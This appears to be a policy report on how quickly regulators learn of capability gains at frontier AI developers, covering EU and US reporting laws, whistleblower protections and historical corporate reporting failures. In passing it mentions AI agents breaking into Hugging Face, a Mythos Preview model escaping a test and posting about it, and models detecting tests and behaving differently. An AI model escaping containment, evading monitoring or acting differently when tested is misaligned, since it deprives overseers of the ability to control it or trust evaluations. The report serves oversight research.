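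The EU's computing threshold can give officials warning before a capability gain happens. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act (European Commission, text as of July 2026), a company has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can start as soon as the company learns that a model will pass the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects companies to estimate a model's total computing power before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. Large runs can take months, so officials in Brussels could hear of a model well before anyone can use it.

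The notice must give the amount of computing power to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. The Commission expects actual or forecast test results only from a company that contests the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The companies with the most capable models therefore have to disclose the least about capability. An unusually large computing figure, such as ten times that of the last run, would still be a useful hint, because the company probably had a reason for the increase.

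Capability gains after the main training run may not trigger a notice to the Commission. The guidelines treat everything a company later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so a few months of further training, or much better tools, would not require a new notice. The company must keep assessing the risks throughout, but that duty is separate from the duty to report them to the Commission.

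It is also unclear how far the EU rules cover models that stay in-house. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as being on the market if the company uses it in internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs part of a chatbot service sold in Europe would probably qualify, but one that only helps researchers in San Francisco design its successor is harder to fit into that wording. Kwon and Casper point to a broader route, under which a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and starts using that system itself. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

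### Systems that regulators have not heard of

Kwon and Casper sort the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps: unclear scope, assessment at fixed points, and information asymmetry.

Their main American example of unclear scope is the word "extensively". California and New York both require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, but neither law defines the term. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. This ambiguity does less damage than it first appears to, because the clauses on quarterly summaries cover internal use of any extent, so a company must still file them even if it is unclear when it must do the review.

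Assessment at fixed points suits products released in numbered versions, but internal systems often aren't developed that way. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that its developer assesses in January, then retrains every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change to be immaterial, it doesn't have to report anything until the next summary is due. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, which it uses to comply with both California's law and the EU Code, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models covered by the EU's AI Act. It considers an update unnecessary if, among other reasons, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves staff from describing a model that customers will soon stop using, but it also means OpenAI canefrain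 from reporting on its current model because a stronger one is coming.

They argue that information asymmetry can make oversight of internal systems circular. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands information about it. With an internal system, the regulator needs facts such as the computing power used in training to establish its authority, but it cannot demand those facts until it has that authority.

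The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, but the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's other main tool, a ban on deploying noncompliant models, would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. A company that kept a system purely internal could therefore ignore the law for years unless an employee reported it.

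The argument is convincing for companies officials have never heard of, but much less so for well-known ones. A regulator does not need to know a model's name to ask OpenAI for a list of every model it has trained with more than 10^26 operations, released or not. California's investigators did roughly this after the Hugging Face incident. By the state's account, they learned of dozens of undisclosed incidents, which they presumably could not have named in advance. But they had the general powers of the attorney general's office, and a public break-in justified using them. SB 53 does not expressly give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand such a list.

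New York's register deals with part of the problem by requiring a developer above the revenue threshold to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of that size. The New York State Senate's text requires the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about its models. A secretive developer with no revenue would not have to register.

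The circularity therefore comes from how legislators wrote these laws, and they could remove it by requiring developers to declare every model above a computing threshold unprompted. The EU's notice does nearly that for models bound for the European market.

### What a company may leave out

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods and model weights are examples, and the design of a company's private tests may be one too. A company may redact the documents it publishes to comply with SB 53 where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. The law does not expressly give any official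 the right to see the original, so the state might need a subpoena to get it.

The right to redact covers only published documents, and the quarterly summaries are not published. A company hardly needs to redact them, since it can leave out almost anything by keeping the summary brief. Its main legal constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Kwon and Casper note that neither state requires companies to submit the test data, methods or incident logs behind a summary, and that neither has an independent way to check a summary's accuracy.

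According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 removed assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Taking the assessments out of public view protected the companies' secrets, but the legislature could have done that and still had the full assessments sent to a confidential office.

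Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws, which otherwise let anyone request government documents. California's office must also limit access to staff with "a specific need to know the information". These rules keep the summaries from rivals and journalists, but they could also mean that news takes longer to reach a responsible official.

New York and California have different rules for sharing the internal-use summaries between agencies, though Kwon and Casper describe both states as allowing their offices to pass reports to other parts of government. New York's law expressly lets its office share the summaries and tells it to consider sending them to the attorney general. California's sharing clause covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention the summaries. The omission is not a ban, and the office could argue that a federal security official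 has a need to know. But a California emergency services employee who read about a startling capability gain in a quarterly summary would have no clear legal route for sending it to the federal government.

If a summary reached a federal agency, it would probably remain confidential. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure, and the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal such material without legal authority.

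SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company building a classified system for the Pentagon might therefore be allowed to tell California nothing about it. Part of the federal government would already know about the system in that case, but the state might not.

### Constitutional limits

US governments cannot demand whatever they like from a company, but the constitutional limits restrict publication more than they restrict confidential reporting.

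The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had given the federal government safety data on its pesticides, and objected when the law allowed officials to disclose some of it. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking that required payment if the law had guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data, but not if the company had known then that officials might disclose it. Under this reasoning, a state that collects AI test results in confidence and keeps them confidential is in a fairly safe position.

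The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts most readily accept rules that require "purely factual and uncontroversial information", a phrase from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. They are stricter when a rule demands opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that this forced the companies to take positions on contested subjects.

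By that logic, a legislature might face less legal risk if it asked developers for more numbers, such as test scores and amounts of computing power. Those are facts, while an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is partly an opinion. A court could still distinguish the social media case, because a confidential report doesn't present a message to the public.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. A regulator with the power to request a developer's internal records would probably have to offer a similar chance. A company determined to delay could use it to add weeks to the reporting lag.

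### The case for secrecy

Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep secrets. A company spends heavily on its models and testing methods, and would have less reason to if competitors could read the results in a public filing. An internal model may also be worth more to a thief than anything the company sells, and each additional copy of its details gives hostile states another place to steal them from. Anthropic gave METR a related reason for its redactions, which was to avoid accelerating other developers. That reason matters to anyone worried about a fast takeoff, because publishing how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same.

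The usual reply is that a company can file secrets with a regulator without publishing them. Kwon and Casper point out that banks, nuclear operators and drug makers already do this, but add that secure facilities and qualified staff are expensive. The EU has a similar arrangement on a small scale. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct companies to send their threshold notices, incident reports and model reports through EU SEND, an encrypted platform that protects the confidentiality of submissions.

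Confidential filing protects secrets from competitors better than from spies, who can break into a government office as well as a company. The best protection against spies is to collect less, and an official needs much less information to recognise a capability gain than a rival would need to reproduce it. The scores that Anthropic disclosed for Model 2 and Mythos 5 on its own research problems show that the unreleased model is stronger but reveal almost nothing about how to build it. They could still help a competitor, since proof that something is possible can justify a large investment in attempting it. That risk is modest, and it is smaller if only a regulator sees the scores.

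Companies therefore have a strong case for keeping weights, training methods and the details of how they speed up their research secret, but a weak case for withholding a model's existence, the computing power behind it or its scores on a few agreed tests.

### Compliance so far

Most of the public evidence on compliance concerns published documents, and much of it comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as high-risk for hacking. The group argued that the rating should have led OpenAI to apply extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that this one could not. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

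The group made a broader complaint in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, commits it to assessing models for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework describes risk tiers, numbered one to three, for most of these dangers. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but assigned none of them a tier. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said of companies under SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but added that they must then follow those rules.

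OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It gave Astra that framework's highest rating for hacking, so the public learned about one of the model's most dangerous skills. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no category for loss of control. That omission is harder to defend two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

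In the newer framework, OpenAI promises risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, which gives it some discretion. But it also states that it currently estimates the probability and severity of loss-of-control risks. If OpenAI made those estimates for the new models, SB 53 appears to require a summary of them at release. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework. The Midas Project has a stronger case than OpenAI on loss of control. Its case on hacking is weaker, because OpenAI published a clear rating under another name.

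Leaving out the tiers also makes a capability gain harder to detect. A model in OpenAI's second tier for loss of control roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade monitoring. One in the third tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects. If a report listed each model's tier, an official could see from a single line that a model had moved up and that something important had changed.

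The Midas Project alleged three violations of SB 53, and the maximum fine would be $3 million if a court found all three. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an industry-wide pattern in which companies set aside these commitments when they conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on the issue, so its account argues one side, but anyone can repeat its method of comparing a company's promises with the company's published reports.

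California accepts the quarterly summaries through a confidential portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal but gives no count of filings. The office's annual reports don't have to mention the summaries either, so the public may never learn whether a company has filed one.

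## Employees, whistleblowers and leaks

A company can leave a capability gain out of its filings, but the staff who produced it will still know about it. Any of them could tell an official the same day, months before the next summary is due. This requires an employee to notice the gain, judge that it matters to people outside the company, find someone to tell, and convince that person.

The news can stall at any of these steps, as it did inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. In the formula for the awareness delay, the first three steps determine when the news arrives through the employee channel, and the last determines whether it counts as credible.

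### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck estimates that working inside a frontier developer is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, meaning everything a well-connected safety researcher would know by then, including rumours. This figure is a guess, though staff at AI companies gave Buck similar estimates. An official with no friends in the industry would presumably learn more from an insider than Buck would.

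At METR's speed-up factor of 1.9, a developer whose work went unseen for 2.5 months could make progress that would ordinarily take nearly five months. At a factor of 10, it could make about two years' worth.

Buck thinks the most important private knowledge concerns how companies train models to behave and how they handle the problems that arise. Buck ranks knowledge of capabilities second because competition had been pushing companies to release models soon after finishing them. Insiders know little about rival companies beyond gossip, and their own employer may keep some projects from them. Buck estimates that a technical employee's knowledge covers more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows.

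People who see a system early may still misjudge it. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it. An employee who uses a model every day may also get used to it and not realize how much it would startle an official.

Buck expected the insiders' advantage to shrink while companies raced to release models, then grow if one company pulled far ahead and no longer needed to release them. The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 described a situation closer to the second.

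### Whom the law protects

SB 53 added a whistleblower section to California's Labor Code (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or use a contract to prevent those disclosures. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the term means employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Other employees have narrower protection under an older state law.

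| | Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, covered employees | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
| California, all employees | Any employee | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
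| EU reporting tool | Anyone with a professional link to a model's provider | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The EU AI Office |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Employees, plus contractors in one version | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | Congress, the Justice Department, or a manager |

It is unclear whether California's definition of who is protected covers the researchers who make models more capable, who are likely to be the first to notice a capability gain. LawAI thinks the law probably covers most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

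A bigger obstacle is that a leap in research ability breaks no law, and an engineer who discovers one may have no specific reason to expect a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. In that case, telling the attorney general would be legally risky. The risk is lower if the company has made a false statement about catastrophic risk, because that violates SB 53 and any employee may report it. But the summaries that companies send to the state are confidential, so few engineers could compare them with what they see at work.

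The law generally does not protect contractors, though developers often hire them to test models for dangers. It also does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. LawAI adds that the term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

Staff may be unable to show from public information that their employer falls under SB 53. According to LawAI, as of 26 January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the law's definition of a frontier developer, and only OpenAI was publicly known to meet the revenue threshold as well. Other companies may have qualified without publishing the figures that would show it. An engineer at one of these companies might know how much computing power went into a model, but a lawyer advising that engineer could not have confirmed it from public sources.

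Companies above the revenue threshold must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except that a report must not go to anyone it accuses. These rules could help a board learn what its managers have missed, but they don't require the company to tell a government. The law allows an employee to call the attorney general on the first day. Waiting for the first monthly update adds about 30 days to the delay, which is ten months of ordinary progress if AI is advancing 10 times faster than usual.

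Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team, and LawAI notes that nothing expressly stops a company from trying to identify the person. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way regardless. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, far too little to deter a large developer.

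In November 2025, the EU AI Office opened a tool that lets people report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but would probably have to rely on anonymity for protection, because European law does not govern most Californian jobs. It is also unclear whether the AI Act, and therefore the tool, covers models that never leave the company.

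On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader rule in the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would let workers who suffered retaliation get their jobs back and recover twice the pay they lost. The bill was referred to a committee the same day, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no further action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

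In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) regard the bill's "substantial and specific" danger standard as its main strength. Federal law has used that standard for government workers for decades, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. An engineer could argue that a model's sudden gain in hacking skill endangered national security without predicting a particular disaster. That argument would be harder to make about a gain in research ability alone.

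### How often insiders speak

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees are an important source of hidden information, but not a dependable one. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than the media or industry regulators (13 percent each), auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator (7 percent).

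Financial rewards made a large difference. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward. Among the named employees who spoke up, 82 percent lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

All of these frauds eventually became public, so the shares do not measure how many others stayed hidden. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light. A capability gain could come to light more or less often than fraud does. Staff have no crime to report, but they also have less reason to be ashamed of the secret, and many enjoy talking about their work.

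AI researchers who speak out can have a lot to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

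In the most recent dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had given his communications with METR as the reason, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) sides with the researchers and points out that OpenAI had just promised to work with outside evaluators. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, and OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

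Colleagues may become more cautious whichever account is true. METR is also not among the recipients SB 53 lists, so an employee who warns an outside evaluator instead of an official could lose the law's protection. Yet the firings evidently did not silence everyone, because less than two months later Axios had more than two dozen sources for its report on unreleased models.

### How early leaks arrive

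Three leaks with known dates show how much warning the press can give.

| Leak | What it revealed | Official announcement | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 22 November 2023 | An OpenAI project called Q*, which some staff considered a possible breakthrough | OpenAI o1, 12 September 2024 | 295 days |
| Reuters, 12 July 2024 | The same project under a new name, Strawberry, and its focus on reasoning | OpenAI o1, 12 September 2024 | 62 days |
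| Fortune, 26 March 2026 | Claude Mythos, from Anthropic's own draft announcement | 7 April 2026 | 12 days |

The earliest leak, a Reuters report that researchers had warned OpenAI's board in a letter, revealed the least. The reporters had not seen the letter, and the only skill they could describe was solving school-level mathematics problems. The public knew from then on that the project existed but had little idea how capable it was, and Buck still describes OpenAI as having kept o1 secret for the ten months that followed.

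The Mythos leak had the shortest lead time but the best evidence, because Fortune had Anthropic's own words. It came from a lapse in the company's security rather than from a whistleblower. An official who acted on the first Q* story would have had much more time but almost no evidence.

### Whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, the extreme form of the feedback loop in AI research, each improvement comes faster than the last. People who think no company could hide one usually argue that too many people would know. Staff talk to friends at other companies, and Buck often hears the best gossip about one developer from employees of another. Staff also change jobs. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers publicly leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week.

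Simple arithmetic shows how much this depends on the number of people. Suppose n employees know the secret, each has a daily chance h of telling an outsider, and officials believe a share b of what they hear. If the employees act independently:

average wait for a believed leak = 1 / (n × h × b)

The table uses an invented value for h, at which one informed employee would talk about once in 50 years.

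| People who know | Average wait if officials believe every leak | Average wait if they believe one in five | Chance of a believed leak within 90 days, at one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 days | 3 months | 63 percent |
| 100 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 9 percent |
| 20 | 2.5 years | 12.5 years | 2 percent |

If a thousand employees knew about a sudden capability gain, the secret would leak within weeks, even if they were all very discreet. The company could probably keep it secret for longer than a fast takeoff would last if only 20 people knew.

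A company can limit how many people know about a capability gain by dividing teams so that most staff see only a fragment of the work. Automating AI research makes this easier, because a few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and the junior staff who would once have done the work could move to other projects. AI workers don't change employers or talk to reporters, and a company can use AI to search its remaining staff's messages for signs of a leak. But AI workers can also disclose information. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a test and posted details of the escape on public websites.

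False alarms make officials less likely to believe warnings. Executives and anonymous accounts announce breakthroughs so often that a true message, such as "our models now do most of our research", could pass for marketing. A worried employee would need evidence an official could check, such as internal test results or logs of the model at work. But confidentiality agreements cover these materials most clearly, and a company's security team watches for anyone copying them.

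The formula treats employees as independent, which they are not. A round of firings can frighten all of them at once, and a company choosing 20 people for a secret project would choose the ones least likely to talk. But an alarming gain would make some of them far more willing to take the risk. Full secrecy for a year therefore seems unlikely at a company organised as OpenAI and Anthropic were in late 2026, with dozens of employees already talking to one news site. It seems much more plausible that officials would hear rumours for a few months without being able to confirm them. At 10 times the ordinary pace, a developer could make two and a half years of ordinary progress in three such months.

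## How late regulators have learned of hazards inside other industries

US law gives carmakers five working days to tell the government about a safety defect. General Motors (GM) reported a faulty ignition switch about 20 months after some of its staff knew it could disable airbags, and more than 12 years after tests first showed that the switch was too weak. The frontier AI laws are too new to have a record of this kind, but regulators of cars, chemicals, aircraft and banks have relied on similar reporting duties for decades.

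| Case | Duty | When the company knew | When the regulator knew | How the regulator found out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's ignition switch | Report a safety defect within five working days | Weak switch: 2001. Link to airbag failures: spring 2012 | February 2014 | GM reported it, months after a lawyer suing the company exposed a hidden design change | $35 million, then $900 million in a criminal case |
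| DuPont's chemical PFOA | Report a substantial risk immediately | June 1981 | March 2001 | A lawyer suing DuPont sent in its documents | $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects |
| Volkswagen's emissions software | Disclose software that changes how emissions controls work | 2006 | September 2015 | University researchers tested cars on the road | $4.3 billion |
| Boeing's MCAS flight software | Give accurate information during certification | November 2016 | After a crash in October 2018 | The crash | $243.6 million criminal penalty |
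| Silicon Valley Bank | File regular accounts and submit to examinations | From 2017, when it first breached its own risk limits | From 2020 | Routine examinations | None for late reporting; the bank failed in March 2023 |

Most of these delays had more than one cause, and GM's had nearly all of them.

### Facts that nobody put together

GM admitted the details of its case in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The company specified an ignition switch that took at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn. Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that early versions fell short, but the engineer in charge approved the part. A driver's knee could knock the key out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine, the power steering and the airbags.

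Some GM employees understood by 2001 that airbags would not deploy in a car without power, but the engineers who discussed the stalling complaints in 2004 and 2005 did not consider this. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the ignition switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later compared model years could not tell why the newer cars were safe.

GM made the connection in spring 2012, when one of a group of employees looking for an electrical fault at a salvage yard noticed how easily a key turned. The group measured the force with scales made for weighing fish, then searched GM's records and found customer complaints and a 2005 bulletin to dealers about the same problem. Measurements with better equipment confirmed the result on 22 May 2012.

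GM's recognition lag was almost 11 years, and its reporting lag was a little over 20 months. Cutting the legal deadline from five working days to one would have made no practical difference to either. OpenAI had the same problem before the Hugging Face attack, but its delay lasted weeks.

### Decisions that there was nothing to report

In June 2005 two of GM's safety executives drove a Chevrolet Cobalt and confirmed that a knee could switch it off. The company still decided that the fault was not a safety concern and turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

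That decision mattered legally because a manufacturer's duty to report arises when it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect affects safety, under the *Consent Order* (2014) that settled the case between GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At GM, only a committee of three vice-presidents could decide that. From spring 2012 until late 2013, staff kept the switch out of the formal process leading to the committee while they looked for a complete explanation and an affordable repair. GM later admitted that it had missed the reporting deadline, so the regulator could punish this conduct, but only after the company had told it about the defect.

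American chemical companies have a stricter duty. They must inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "immediately" once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk. This is a better trigger than GM's because it doesn't depend on a committee's decision, but it still failed at DuPont for almost 20 years. New York and Illinois will use a similar test for AI incidents.

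According to EPA (2013), a memorandum explaining the agency's settlement with DuPont, the company had evidence by 15 June 1981 that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon products, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The agency learned of this on 6 March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water. Bilott's documents also showed that DuPont had known since 1987 that PFOA levels in the water of nearby homes exceeded the company's own exposure guideline.

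DuPont argued that the human data merely confirmed results from laboratory animals that it had already given the government. The EPA disagreed because it had never had human data on this question. DuPont's argument is weak for evidence this important, but a company can make it about almost any new finding. An AI developer whose latest model scores a little higher than the last could say that officials already knew the trend.

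In 1997 the EPA used its powers under a waste permit to ask DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 results. A regulator that asks an AI developer to disclose everything it knows about a model's capabilities could also get an incomplete answer, so it would need a way to check.

The fine was also much smaller than the law seemed to allow. The EPA could seek up to $27,500 for each day of delay, or $183.8 million for the 1981 data alone. But a judge might have counted only the last five years, which would have capped the fine at $16.6 million, or treated the omission as less disruptive, which would have reduced it to $6.1 million. DuPont settled all eight of the agency's allegations for a $10.25 million penalty and the $6.25 million in projects. ENR, a construction industry magazine, called it the largest civil penalty the EPA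 had collected and reported that DuPont admitted no liability. Even if the whole penalty were for the 1981 data, it would come to about $1,400 for each day of delay.

### Concealment

Volkswagen concealed from the start that its engineers could not make certain diesel engines meet US limits on nitrogen oxides. From 2006 they developed software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the emissions controls up only for its duration, so the cars passed regulators' standard test. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. The company blamed technical faults for another 16 months before it admitted using the software.

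The Volkswagen case is an unusually close parallel with AI, because frontier models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. But the researchers could buy or borrow a Volkswagen, which nobody can do with a purely internal model.

MCAS was software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing expanded it during development to act at low speeds too. According to the Justice Department, two Boeing pilots discovered the change in November 2016 and hid it from the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training airline pilots needed. That group learned of the change only after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A second crash killed 157 more the following March. Boeing accepted the department's account in a 2021 settlement, although a jury later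 acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

The FAA had made itself easier to mislead by delegating much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees who acted as the agency's representatives. This long-standing practice saves the agency from hiring thousands of engineers, but an official who depends on the company's staff to decide what deserves attention will tend to see what they choose to show. Auditors who report only to the AI companies that hire them would pose the same danger.

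GM also concealed information, mostly through its choice of words. The manager who oversaw its bulletins to dealers kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin on the ignition switch because NHTSA was sensitive to stalling and might have noticed. In October 2012, five months after the tests at the salvage yard, GM staff gave the agency a presentation on how promptly the company handled safety defects.

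Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline. Prosecutors instead charged GM with concealing the defect from its regulator and with wire fraud, and the company forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. That was about 26 times the $35 million maximum penalty for reporting late. A company that expects to be caught therefore risks a far larger penalty for a misleading statement than for a late report, so saying nothing could look safer.

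### Regulators that already had the evidence

NHTSA received its first data on the ignition switch in 2003, 11 years before GM's report. The agency got its best evidence in June 2007, when GM handed over a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a crash that had killed two teenagers. The trooper had worked out that the key had probably slipped and prevented the airbags from deploying, and had found five similar complaints on NHTSA's website.

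Two NHTSA employees reviewed that report, and neither noted the trooper's explanation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). One saw that the ignition had been in the wrong position but attributed the airbags' failure to the long gap between the car's first and last impacts. In November 2007 the agency considered a proposal to investigate the airbags but did not pursue it. The employee assigned to keep watching the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over the task.

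Regulators had received the information through a credible channel by June 2007, so the remaining six years and eight months of the awareness delay count as comprehension lag in the formula.

The inspector general's audit shows how an agency can miss evidence it already has. One employee first screened roughly 330 consumer complaints a day, spending seconds on each and setting aside about 90 percent. Three of the specialists who analysed airbag incidents had no training in airbags. Carmakers also sent quarterly warning data, but half of the eight specialists said they were less likely to rely on it because it could be months old. Officials could discount California's quarterly summaries of internal AI use for the same reason.

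NHTSA also had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check those data. The head of its defects office said the agency relied on an "honor system". Staff knew that some companies wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. Staff asked about inconsistencies, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company confessed more than two years later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by Governor Newsom, instead recommends "trust but verify", citing the history of consumer products and energy. NHTSA's record is also a strong argument for verifying what companies report.

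The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that regulators may respond too late even when they have honest figures and regular access. The bank had invested customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its public accounts for the end of 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against $16 billion of equity. Federal Reserve examiners had noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

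The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was, and that they were slow to make it fix the problems they identified. Only the first failure is a delay in awareness. Supervisors had years to study the risk as it gradually built up, but only about two days once the crisis began.

### How often companies report late

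Famous failures are weak evidence of how companies usually behave. Medical devices provide a much larger sample, because manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. It covered 4.43 million reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

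| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71 percent |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5 percent |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1 percent |
| Unknown, because the dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5 percent |

*Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, says more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. The reports known to be late make up 13.5 percent of all reports, or 16 percent of those with valid dates.

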